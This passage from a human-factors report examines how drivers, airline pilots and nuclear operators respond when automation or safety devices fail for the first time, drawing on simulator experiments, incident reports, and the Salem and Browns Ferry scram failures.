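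The hazard was a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car in the lane. The driver could first see it about 11 seconds before reaching it, as the test car came over a crest. With about eight seconds left, the vehicle in front hid it again. That vehicle then swerved out of the lane, and the object reappeared about 60 metres ahead, three seconds away. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

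Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Some never even put their hands on the wheel.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what the drivers expected. Inattention seems a less likely cause, because the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel when required. Slowness in reaching the wheel also seems unlikely, since drivers who were already holding it did not crash less often. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. Of these, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, despite having been told otherwise, and 77% said that they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late.

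On this explanation, the driver sees the bag and predicts that the car will avoid it, just as the car has dealt with everything else for half an hour. The driver waits for the car to move and, with only three seconds to go, has no time left when the prediction turns out to be wrong. Unlike someone who looks without seeing, this driver may know perfectly well that there is a bag in the road but fails to grasp the need to act.

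The trust ratings may be biased, because drivers gave them after the event, and someone who has just driven into a garbage bag has an obvious motive for saying that the car should have stopped. Attention may also have played a larger part than the final seconds suggest. In a further analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 70% of those who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead during the previous half hour. Trust in the car could have caused both their looking away from the road and their wrong prediction. Vasta and Biondi (2025) point out in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that research on attention in partly automated cars gives mixed results. Since all 76 drivers used the automation, there is no way to tell how many people driving manually would have hit the object.

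Even so, the experiment is a serious problem for any plan that relies on telling people about a system's limits. These drivers had heard within the past hour or so that the car might not avoid an object in the lane, yet more than a quarter of them let the car hit one that was straight ahead in daylight. The other 55 avoided it, so the instructions and the drivers' own judgement were enough for most people, but not for a safety case that needed nearly everyone to respond.

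A request to take over may work better than general instructions. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a second test-track experiment in which drivers did not have to supervise the car, but it issued a request to take control shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver took over and nobody collided. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the request may not fully explain the result. Nor would such a request help if the device failed silently. The depot's lamp serves as a request of this kind, provided it lights and the operator believes it.

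### Whether more automation makes failure worse

If Bainbridge is right, the more of a job the automation has been doing, the worse people should cope when it fails. Researchers call how much of the job the automation does the degree of automation. An aid that only diagnoses a fault has a lower degree than one that also chooses the remedy, and one that also carries out the remedy has a higher degree still.

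*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 studies that had varied the degree of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work when it functioned properly, but they performed worse when it failed. They also had poorer situation awareness, meaning that they knew less about what the system was doing. The researchers named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

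The trade-off depends on which part of the job the machine takes over. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people gained most in normal conditions from automation that carried out actions for them, but recovered less well when that kind of automation failed. Manzey's first experiment hints at a similar pattern. In the final 40 minutes, the students had to manage without the aid. Those whose aid had only given advice controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had carried out repairs did slightly worse than before, a small loss of skill after only two hours. The degree of automation made no clear difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis (43%, 50% and 36%, from the least automated aid to the most), but with 14 students in each group, only a very large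 difference would have shown up.

Few of the 18 studies used professional operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Eight crews carried out procedures with a computerised aid set to different degrees of automation, and each time a pressure relief valve failed to close. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, the crews had better situation awareness with more automation. They also handled the failure no worse, and their workload did not change. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

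Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested a failure of the aid. The fault was in a valve, and an aid that is working properly might well help a crew deal with that. They also objected that situation awareness was measured by asking operators how important various readings were, which a well-trained operator can answer without knowing what the readings currently show. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during a failure. Eight crews may also have been too few to detect an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no loss of performance, which weakens the objection about sample size but not the others.

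Wickens and colleagues also noted that operators reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down. Bainbridge would have predicted this complaint, but it is not evidence that the operators performed worse, and the measurements suggest that they did not.

The objection about the valve weakens the study as a test of the lumberjack effect, but it makes the study more relevant to a failed safety device. The depot's operator also faces a stuck valve, with a lamp that may be working perfectly. On that reading, the nuclear crews' results are some reassurance that trained people with a good aid aren't necessarily helpless when the equipment beneath it fails. The reassurance is limited because each crew met a stuck valve in all four of its scenarios, and only the first could have surprised it much.

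The lumberjack effect has reasonable support in the laboratory but remains unproven in control rooms. One large, careful experiment with professional crews would do more to settle the dispute than further arguments about the existing data. In that experiment, the aid itself would fail once after a long faultless run.

### What counts as an automation failure

The dispute about the valve led to a more general one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had never properly defined failure. Under a narrow definition, automation fails only when it suddenly stops working or gives wrong output, which excludes some of the real events that worry people most, including three aviation cases the article reviews. Under a broad definition, it fails whenever it does something its operator did not expect, which covers so much that researchers cannot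 easily test predictions about failure.

Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification between the two. It includes breakdowns, such as a lost function. It also includes systems whose parts all work but combine badly, systems used in conditions they weren't designed for, and systems that mislead users by changing mode without making this obvious.

A journal published their article with fifteen replies. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) offered a complementary classification of the failures. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to widen the subject to whole systems of several people and several machines. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), questioned the emphasis on types of failure. He argued that human performance specialists should concentrate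 on what the display shows the crew about the automation, since crews can get into trouble even when the automation performs exactly as designed.

In the test-track experiment, the car did not avoid an object in the lane. The drivers had been told this might happen, so it was not a failure by the narrow definition, though for the 21 drivers who crashed the car had failed completely. Counting only breakdowns would exclude this experiment, one of the most informative studies available, from the evidence on first failures.

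Mumaw's point also applies to the depot. If the inlet valve sticks open and the lamp lights, the operator has a clear signal to believe or doubt. The same valve can also stick just short of closed, while the lamp stays dark and the level in the tank slowly rises. The operator then has to notice, without any prompt, that a device that has always worked has stopped working. Most laboratory studies stage abrupt, complete failures, and participants in the 2024 exchange widely agreed that experiments need a more realistic range.

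## Trained crews in simulators and in service

Most participants in the experiments on first failures were students or ordinary drivers, with an hour or two of practice at most. Airline pilots have thousands of hours of experience, and they return to a simulator every year to rehearse engine failures and other emergencies. If expertise and drills are enough to prepare people for rare failures, pilots should handle them well.

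The drills are narrow, however. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) explains that American airlines had little simulator time and spent it mostly on manoeuvres the regulator required. Instructors often gave a crew one malfunction after another, and reset the simulator before the crew had finished dealing with the last one. In training, crews almost never met a fault that had no checklist, or a checklist that did not work. After accidents such as the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, regulators told airlines to prepare pilots for startle and surprise as well.

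### Startle, surprise and automation surprise

Startle is a brief bodily reflex to a sudden stimulus. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it typically comes within a tenth of a second, and that the person blinks, raises the shoulders and bends the elbows. If the threat persists, the heart speeds up and a general stress response follows.

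Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they see. It can happen without startle, as when a cockpit display quietly goes blank. A lightning strike in a forecast thunderstorm can startle a pilot without being much of a surprise. At the fuel depot, a lamp that lights for the first time in years would surprise the operator but probably not startle them.

In an automation surprise, an automatic system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Burian and her co-authors describe an example from Sweden in 1991, when an MD-81 airliner's engines took in ice during take-off and began to surge, meaning that the airflow through them became unstable. An automatic system then raised the engine power without the pilots' knowledge, which made the surging worse and helped to destroy both engines. Neither the pilots nor their airline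 had known that the aircraft had such a system. The automation had not broken, so this would not count as an automation failure in the narrow sense.

### How a person replaces a wrong picture

*Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019) sets out a model of what happens in a surprised pilot's mind. The model builds on the theory of frames, or working stories, that Sieck, Klein and colleagues applied to army officers. The pilot's current frame guides where they look, how they interpret each reading and what they do next. Readings that fit the frame strengthen it.

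A reading that does not fit the pilot's frame causes surprise only if the mismatch is large enough. The pilot may miss a small mismatch, especially if the frame makes it seem unlikely. A surprised pilot can dismiss the reading as a mistake, add a detail to the frame that accounts for it, or replace the frame. Landman calls the last option reframing, and people tend to avoid it, perhaps to save effort.

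The depot's operator has the same choices when the lamp lights. The operator can decide that the lamp is faulty, which keeps the frame in which the valve always works, that the valve is slow today, which adds a detail to the frame, or that the valve has failed and the tank is about to overflow, which replaces the frame. Replacing the frame takes the most mental work, which may be partly why operators explain a warning away.

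Reframing is also risky, because a pilot who has given up one frame and not yet found another has no way to connect the readings and tends to react to them one at a time. Stress makes this worse by weakening the slow, deliberate reasoning that reframing needs and drawing attention to whatever looks most threatening.

Pilot trainers sometimes describe panic as a "hijack", in which emotion takes over the rational brain, but Landman thinks this overemphasizes fear. In the incidents she reviewed, crews often first underestimated or disbelieved the problem and showed signs of high stress afterwards. If she is right, teaching people to stay calm will only partly help, because a calm person can still misunderstand the situation.

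An expert has more frames to choose from and can often find the right one faster. But Landman notes that some studies found expertise gave no benefit in unfamiliar situations, or was even a slight disadvantage, possibly because long experience of normal flights makes a pilot's frames rigid.

### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warns that startled or surprised pilots can discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. The obvious test is to give trained pilots the same emergency twice, once as they practised it and once as a surprise.

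Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training. The pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways. One of the emergencies was wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. Landman notes that pilots had trouble recognising it and responding correctly when it came unannounced.

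A perfect score from 18 pilots does not rule out a substantial failure rate among pilots in general. If 15% of all pilots would get a particular emergency wrong, a group of 18 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. The contrast between the two conditions is more informative because the same pilots faced both. They plainly knew the procedures but found it hard to recognise, without a prompt, which one the situation called for.

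Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, made the comparison stricter by giving 20 airline pilots the same aerodynamic stall twice. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover. The pilots first practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. In one test, the experimenters told the pilots that a stall would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, the experimenters said that a new part of the experiment, on motion illusions, had begun. Just as the stall started, they asked the pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers. Half the pilots had the expected stall first, and half had the surprise stall first.

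The researchers checked four steps of the recommended recovery.

| Step | Pilots who did it, stall expected | Pilots who did it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle before steering | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down before correcting the roll | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down enough, and not pull up again too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

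Together, the pilots carried out 58% of the steps when they expected the stall and 25% when they did not. Fourteen of the 20 did worse in the surprise test, and none did better. The pilots also took 4.1 seconds to respond to the surprise stall and 2.0 seconds to respond to the expected one, though part of the difference must come from the sickness scale, which made them look away from their instruments.

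Yet every pilot recovered safely both times. They lost about 1,700 feet of height on average when surprised and 1,500 when ready. All 40 recoveries were successes if a plan requires only that the aircraft survive, but if it requires all four steps, at most three of the 20 surprised pilots succeeded, since only three used the trim.

Few pilots were fluent even when they knew the stall was coming, because they had practised only briefly. Landman and colleagues accept that fully trained pilots might resist the effect of surprise. Casner's pilots knew their drills perfectly, and many still struggled when surprised. But his emergencies also looked different from the practised ones, whereas Landman's stall was identical.

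Chen and her co-authors tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight short scenarios in a simulator, including an engine failure, shifting cargo, a lightning strike and a display that went blank. While flying, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. The speed of their answers shows how much attention they had to spare.

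Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each additional point of startle they reported on a five-point scale. Surprise had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for startle and for differences between scenarios. Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less.

This seems to contradict Landman's view that surprise matters more than startle, but the startle effect is small. Going from the lowest startle rating to the highest would add only about a fifth of a second. An engine failure added more than that compared with a normal take-off, whatever the pilot's startle and surprise, probably because the pilot had to fight the controls. The surprising events may also have needed little reframing, as Chen and her co-authors suggest, because a pilot whose display goes blank can see at once what is wrong. The button task also measures spare attention, not whether a pilot chose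 the right action. A fraction of a second may matter to a startled pilot close to the ground, but the wrong frame is the greater danger for an operator who has several minutes before a tank overflows.

### Practice with more variety

If pilots fail because they practise each emergency in only one form, more varied training should help. Landman tested this with 20 airline pilots in a simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft that few of them knew well. All 20 practised handling engine or rudder failures for about half an hour. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the aircraft turns and rolls towards the weaker side, which the pilot has to counter with the controls.

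Ten pilots repeated each type of failure in a block, and the instructor told them in advance what would fail and how to respond. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, and the wind, the timing and the side of the failure changed from run to run. The instructor told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained the failure after the first of each pair of runs.

Both groups then faced a combination of failures that nobody had practised. The right engine slowly lost most of its power, the left engine faltered briefly, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land, a pilot had to realise that at low speed the controls would become too weak to hold the aircraft straight against the uneven thrust. The safe solutions were to come in fast or use very little power.

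Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in the air. Some pilots in that group added power as they lost control, which made the turning force stronger. This is one of the largest training effects in the research on surprise, and it came from rearranging the practice without adding more.

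The pilots with varied practice were no quicker to name the failed engine or rudder. They also did not do clearly better in another surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator drifted further and further from the true speed. Both groups took about two minutes to work out what was wrong, and they rated themselves equally surprised. With so few pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but not one as large as the difference between nine successes and two.

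Variety most likely taught the pilots how uneven engines behave, and they could apply this to a new case. It did not make them better at handling surprises in general. Becker and colleagues found something similar in visual search, where test images helped people find only the kind of target those images contained.

The test also took place within about an hour of the practice. An operator may have to remember the lesson for decades before facing a failure that happens once in 10,000 demands, and the experiment provides no evidence on how long people remember it.

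### A general method for any surprise

Nobody can rehearse every possible failure, so some trainers teach a general routine. Landman tested one called COOL, which stands for calm down, observe the instruments, outline the problem and lead with a plan. Twelve airline pilots learned and practised it, and another twelve had the same training flights without it. All 24 then flew four scenarios with unannounced problems: uneven wing flaps, shifting cargo, a false stall alarm and a faulty airspeed indicator.

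The routine helped modestly with planning. The median pilot who used it made 50% of the decisions that Landman had defined as prudent, such as leaving extra room for the final approach, compared with 40% for the median pilot who did not. The routine made no difference to whether pilots understood what had gone wrong. In the cargo scenario, no pilot in either group worked out that the cargo had moved.

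The routine also made pilots' responses worse in the first few seconds. The median pilot with the routine carried out 60% of the immediate actions needed to keep the aircraft safe, compared with 80% for the other group. When the flaps became uneven, all 12 pilots without the routine kept the aircraft from rolling too far, but only eight of the 12 with it did. The instructor had said clearly that flying the aircraft came first, but when shifting cargo threw the nose up, at least five pilots began to call out instrument readings before they had regained control. Landman suggests that taking part in an experiment may have made the pilots too eager to use the routine. In a real emergency, anyone who has learned a procedure but not when to start it could make the same error.

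Pilots can also fail to use a general method at all. The airline Luxair tested a simpler one during its regular simulator training. A startled pilot was supposed to look out of the side window, then turn slowly past the instruments to face the other pilot. This was meant to give a view of the whole situation and prevent a hasty reaction. Fifty-six pilots watched an eight-minute video about the method and then flew a scenario with a bomb explosion or a double engine malfunction. Only 13 used it. The others mostly said they had forgotten it or that it did not seem to apply.

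In the COOL experiment, by contrast, nearly all the pilots used the routine in every scenario. They had practised it several times, had the four steps on a card attached to the control column, and knew the experiment was about it. The Luxair pilots were in an ordinary training session, so their behaviour is a better guide to what a short briefing achieves. They also disliked the method, and many saw no point in looking out of the window. Both results suggest that people are unlikely to use a routine in an emergency unless they have practised it, understand its purpose and have a reminder in front of them.

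### What pilots report from service

Pilots in a simulator know they are safe, a weakness that no experimenter can remove. To study real emergencies, Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, searched pilots' reports from January 1999 to July 2000 in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential American scheme. They found 107 that described a relevant emergency or malfunction.

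They called 22 of these "textbook" emergencies. These generally involved a single malfunction that crews practise often in the simulator and that has a good checklist. One pilot wrote that a first engine shutdown in 20 years of flying had felt like the thousandth. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes later set out the results in full:

| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
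| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Other | 6 | 79 | 85 |
| Total | 25 | 82 | 107 |

Crews handled 86% of the textbook emergencies well, but only 7% of the others. There are several reasons to doubt that practice accounts for the whole difference.

Pilots chose which events to report, and nobody verified their accounts. They had more reason to report an emergency if it went badly. If crews handled half of the unusual emergencies well, pilots would have had to report the bad ones about 13 times as often as the good ones to produce these figures, which would be a strong bias but not an impossible one. A general tendency to report failures would affect both rows of the table, so it could not create the gap between them. But the tendency may differ by type of event. A pilot may well report an engine shutdown however smoothly it went, and report an odd smell only if something went wrong afterwards.

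The coding is a more serious problem. "Handled well" meant that the crew worked well with the cabin staff and controllers and that the procedures were well written and easy to use, so an event could count as badly handled because of a confusing checklist, even if the pilots did everything they could. A good checklist was also part of the definition of a "textbook" emergency. An emergency with a bad checklist was therefore likely to count as both unusual and badly handled, and some of the gap between the rows follows from the definitions. The table is good evidence that aviation as a whole copes much better with the emergencies it has prepared for, but it is weaker evidence about the pilots themselves. The 7% figure should not be used to estimate how often trained people respond correctly to an unfamiliar failure.

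In one departure from plan, a pilot whose landing gear would not extend went through the procedure for that failure six times in a row. This retrying broke no rule, since many pilots seemed to have no guidance on how often to repeat a procedure. Another pilot reset a faulty wing anti-icing system once, saw it fail again, and diverted to another airport.

Some crews also explained away warning signs. The cabin crew on one flight heard a loud noise and smelled rubber before take-off. The captain told them that the aircraft had probably run over the runway centreline lights, and took off. He or she decided to turn back only after more conversations with the cabin crew during the climb. Several pilots reported that their airline had ignored repeated false warnings, and one predicted that crews would start to disregard the smoke alarm in the cargo hold.

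Some pilots deliberately skipped parts of a checklist or tried other remedies before opening it. Others completed the checklist and then treated the flight as normal again, without considering how the lost system would affect the rest of the journey. Money and blame also influenced decisions. One pilot admitted that in a real engine fire, fear of punishment for delaying passengers might have made them reluctant to shut down the engine.

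Landman and colleagues cite a field survey of Dutch pilots by Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts as evidence that automation surprises are quite frequent but seldom have consequences. Pilots therefore get some everyday practice with small surprises, unlike the operator of a device that almost never fails.

Larger searches of incident reports can show how often pilots mention surprise, but not how well they coped. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites an analysis of reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 involving surprise and 134 involving startle. A more recent search for the words found 4,361 for surprise and 583 for startle. Surprise was about seven times as common as startle in both counts, which fits Landman's emphasis on surprise. But pilots may use an everyday word like "surprised" even for an event that was hardly disruptive.

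### What practice carries over

Set actions carry over best from training to real emergencies. Casner's pilots performed them perfectly when the emergency took its familiar form, and the reports from service include many engine shutdowns and similar emergencies that crews handled as planned. Crews can also use practised actions in an emergency that nobody rehearsed. In 1988, an 18-foot section of a Boeing 737's fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet. The crew had no procedure for losing part of the cabin, but they had practised many of the actions they needed. They landed 13 minutes later and estimated that they had completed all or much of 17 different checklists, mostly from memory.

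That crew could hardly doubt that something was wrong. In less obvious emergencies, someone must first recognise that a set action is needed, and ordinary drills don't practise this because the instructor announces the problem. Airlines also tend to rehearse only a small share of possible emergencies. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* reports that over 96% of the incidents in which pilots abandoned a take-off at high speed had causes other than engine failure, and that burst tyres were four times as common as engine failures.

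People can practise recognition, but there is less evidence about how best to do it. In a later experiment by Landman (2023), some pilots caused a stall themselves and watched it develop, while others had to recover at once from a situation the instructor had set up. The first group recognised the signs of a stall somewhat better, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. In a surprise test, that group pushed the nose down less violently but felt more time pressure.

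General habits carry over much less. Varied practice prepared pilots for new forms of the problem they had studied but did not clearly help them with a different problem. The COOL routine improved pilots' planning after the first shock but not their diagnosis, and it reduced their control somewhat at the start. No experiment in this report showed a general skill of handling surprises that people could learn in one setting and use in any other.

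This is a reason for the depot to vary the drill, so that the valve sometimes sticks halfway or the lamp stays dark while the level rises. That should prepare the operator for more of the ways a valve can fail. If a failure occurred that nobody thought to include, the manager would have to rely on the operator having enough time to work out what was happening.

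## Nuclear plant cases: shutdown systems and valves that failed

Nuclear plant operators, unlike pilots in a simulator, cannot assume they are safe when a safety device fails. Several such failures led to long official inquiries.

These inquiries are open to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events that could have ended in several ways. People who were told the ending rated it as more likely than people who were not, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An investigator who knows that a valve was stuck will soon find the reading that showed it, but the operator had to pick out that reading from a hundred others.

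Selection bias is the other problem, since Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima became famous because reactors were destroyed. Two less famous cases, at Salem and Browns Ferry, are fairer tests. Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged at either plant. The NRC investigated because a shutdown system had failed, and would have done so however the operators had responded.

### Salem, 22 February 1983

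Salem Unit 1 is a reactor in New Jersey. Electromagnets hold its control rods above the core, and their current passes through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opens, the rods drop and the reactor shuts down. This automatic shutdown, called a scram, fails only if both breakers stick closed. The NRC had been assuming that scrams failed about 3 times in 100,000 demands.

On the evening of 22 February, operators were raising the reactor's power after refuelling and had reached 20%. They switched part of the plant's electrical supply from one transformer to another, a routine step, and one circuit went dead. According to the NRC's written answers to Senator Joseph Biden (1983), the crew lost a reactor coolant pump, the normal lighting, and the controls and instruments for the only main feedwater pump in use. That pump supplied the steam generators, which carry heat away from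 the reactor, and their water level began to fall fast.

The supervisor ordered a manual scram, but the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to refit it before turning the switch. At about the same time, the water level fell far enough to trigger an automatic scram, but both breakers stuck. The manual scram worked 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal.

Nobody in the control room noticed that the automatic scram had failed. Many alarms were sounding, the operator was busy with the broken switch, and the reactor shut down when the crew expected it to. They then cleared the panel that shows which alarm came first, without noting what it showed.

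The crew did not know the breakers had stuck, so the 3.6 seconds does not measure how fast they reacted to the failure. In *Salem Restart Evaluation*, the NRC staff's review of whether the plant could reopen, Dircks (1983) found that 20 seconds had passed between the loss of power and the automatic signal. The crew had spent those seconds working out that the reactor needed to shut down, and they would have turned the switch at the same moment if the breakers had worked.

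### The restart

Plant staff reviewed the event the next day. Their best evidence was a computer printout that listed each event with its exact time. They checked the order of events but not the gaps between them. The automatic signal came first on the list, so they concluded that it had shut down the reactor, and the plant reported this to the NRC. A working breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so the 3.6-second gap was clear evidence that the breakers had failed to open on the automatic signal. But no procedure required anyone to look at the timing. NRC commissioner John Ahearne wanted the answer to Biden to add that staff lacked training in using the printout.

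The utility gave a different account of its review in the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983), a standard form that the plant's owner fills in. It wrote that the investigation had concentrated on the reasons for the manual scram. On either account, nobody checked whether the breakers had opened at the automatic system's first signal. The station's assistant general manager approved a restart that afternoon, convinced that his staff had understood and corrected the problems.

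Salem's staff had reasons to think that their breakers were worse than average, although it was natural to assume that the automatic scram had worked, since it nearly always does. In August 1982, one of the two breakers on the neighbouring Unit 2 failed a test. The utility blamed a faulty coil and replaced it. In January 1983, one of Unit 2's breakers opened 25 minutes late during a real demand, though the other had already shut down the reactor. This time the utility blamed dirt and corrosion.

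After the January failure, workers also cleaned and lubricated the breakers on Unit 1, which had received no preventive maintenance since they were installed in 1976. The breakers then passed their tests. A representative of Westinghouse, the manufacturer, supervised the work, but neither the representative nor the workers knew about maintenance advice that Westinghouse had issued in 1974 after a breaker stuck at another plant. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) lists similar single-breaker failures at four plants besides Salem. Each failure was harmless because the second breaker worked, so each could be mistaken for an isolated fault, but together they were evidence of a common cause that might disable both breakers at once.

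### Salem, 25 February 1983

Just after midnight on 25 February, the reactor was at 12% power when the water in one steam generator again fell too low. The automatic system signalled for a scram, but both breakers stuck again. The operators shut down the reactor by hand 25 seconds later.

In both events, the operators took about 25 seconds to work out that the reactor needed to shut down. They seemed much slower this time because they began to assess the plant only when the alarm sounded, whereas on 22 February the loss of power had given them a 20-second start.

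On 25 February the operators did not scram the reactor as soon as they saw the alarm. They told the NRC's interviewers that they doubted the alarm panel, because nearby panels and an unrelated alarm on the same panel had given trouble. They checked other instruments, decided that the reactor had to shut down, and turned the switch. They took about 30 minutes to realise that the automatic system had failed. Until then they were unsure whether the alarm had been genuine, and they sent technicians to test the equipment. The technicians traced the fault to the breakers about two hours after the event.

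This was sensible doubt rather than explaining away, because the operators looked for separate evidence and acted on what they found. They took the correct planned action because of the state of the plant, not because they knew a safety device had failed. Wickens's air traffic controllers coped with false alerts in a similar way.

The operators had little help from the status panel or the written procedure. According to Dircks, those interviewed could not say whether a red light on the panel meant that the system had called for a scram or that the breakers had opened. The procedure included instructions to scram by hand if power stayed high or rods failed to drop, but none to do so in response to the alarm.

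Twenty-five seconds would probably have been fast enough even at full power. The NRC considered a severe case in which a reactor of this type lost all its main feedwater at full power. A manual scram within 30 seconds would prevent any appreciable heating. After about a minute and a half, the pressure could exceed the level at which valves needed for emergency cooling might deform. In that case, the crew could have hesitated for half a minute, but they would have been far too late if they had waited until they were sure the breakers had failed.

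### Good operators in a careless organisation

Plant staff discovered the first failure on 26 February, when they re-examined the printout after questions from the NRC. The NRC had not known about the failure either. Its bulletin of 25 February states that nobody could tell whether the manual or the automatic signal had shut down the reactor on 22 February.

If the breakers had worked on 25 February, the earlier failure would probably have stayed hidden. An alert operator who acts at almost the same moment as the automatic system can hide the system's failure, so similar failures may be missing from the records of other plants. This is the reverse of the problem Bainbridge warned about, in which automation hides a fault from its operators.

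The NRC found that the operators responded satisfactorily in both events but that the review between the events was inadequate. It blamed managers for failing to insist on attention to detail and to procedures, and proposed a fine of $850,000. *Corrective Action Program Related to Reactor Trip Breaker Failures* (1983), by the utility, PSE&G, describes the circumstances as an isolated event and the company's management systems as basically sound. That is hard to accept, since breakers at the station had failed on four occasions in about six months. One NRC commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, did not share his colleagues' confidence that anyone had found and fixed the underlying causes.

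Of the five responses, the reviewers' was to miss the sign of failure. Restarting had the same effect as retrying because it put the reactor back into service with the same fault, though the reviewers did not know the fault existed. The operators had only seconds and faced many alarms, while the reviewers had most of a day and a printout that showed the failure.

Salem then changed its procedure to require operators to scram the reactor by hand as soon as the alarm and the status panel both showed that the automatic system had signalled a scram, without first assessing the whole plant. All 56 licensed staff attended a training session of about three hours and took a written test. NRC staff looked at five of the test papers, and only one listed all seven steps for a manual scram correctly, even though the staff had just studied them. The NRC also wanted operators to practise, and the utility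 agreed that each would carry out the steps in order in the control room or a simulator before the restart.

### Browns Ferry 3, 1980

According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, Salem was the first American commercial plant where an automatic scram failed on a valid signal. But a manual scram had partly failed three years earlier, and engineers had argued about the danger since the 1960s. Lochbaum's critical history for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (2018), describes a 1977 article in an industry journal whose title called the issue a "nonproblem". Scrams had already failed at a German reactor in 1963 and at an American military one in 1970. The article suggested leaving such failures out of the statistics, a clear case of people explaining failures away when they were under no time pressure.

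On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama were shutting down the reactor to repair a leaking pipe. At 1:31 a.m., with power at about 35%, they pressed the scram buttons. All the rods on the west side of the core went in, but 76 rods on the east side stopped partway.

The operators could see the position of every rod, so they knew at once that the scram had gone wrong. Each rod also had a blue light that came on only when the valves that drive the rod had opened (NRC, 1980). All the lights were on, so the electrical signal had got through and the problem was probably in the water system that pushes the rods. Other instruments indicated that the nuclear reaction had stopped overall, and a computer printout a minute later showed no part of the core producing too much power.

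The crew waited four and a half minutes, reset the system and scrammed again. They did this until every rod was in.

| Scram | Draining time beforehand | Rods still partly out afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | – | 76 |
| Second | 94 seconds | 59 |
| Third | 53 seconds | 47 |
| Fourth | 160 seconds | 0 |

The whole sequence took 14 minutes. When a rod goes in, it pushes water out into a large pipe, which should be empty. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, concluded that the pipe serving the east side was already nearly full, so the rods could move only until the remaining space ran out. Each reset let some of the water drain, which made room for the rods to move further on the next scram. At the normal rate, about 18 gallons would have drained before the second scram and 10 before the third, which roughly accounts for how far the rods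 moved each time.

Whether this was retrying is debatable. The operators repeated an action that had failed, and they did not know how the water had got there, which investigators never found out for certain either. But they recorded the rod positions after each attempt, and the NRC's inspectors wrote that they had acted deliberately and understood the system. Their written procedures did not cover these symptoms, so they had to reason through a situation they had not rehearsed. The inspectors called their response "most satisfactory". Pressing the scram buttons repeatedly without a reset would have achieved little, because the water would have had nowhere to go.

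Other safety devices hindered the crew. They tried to drive the rods in one at a time, but a system designed to enforce the correct order of rod movements blocked them from selecting any. To reset the scram, they also had to bypass a switch that shuts down the reactor if the discharge system holds too much water. That switch had given no warning of the original problem. Its sensors were in a separate tank at the end of a long narrow drain, and Lanik found that the pipe could fill with water without setting them off.

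Lochbaum writes that the reactor kept operating at lower power after the first scram. The NRC's inspectors concluded instead that the scram had stopped the chain reaction in the core as a whole, although they could not rule out that it continued in small areas. If the inspectors were right, the crew had time to think, so the event tested them less severely than a failed scram at full power would have.

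### Three Mile Island, 1979

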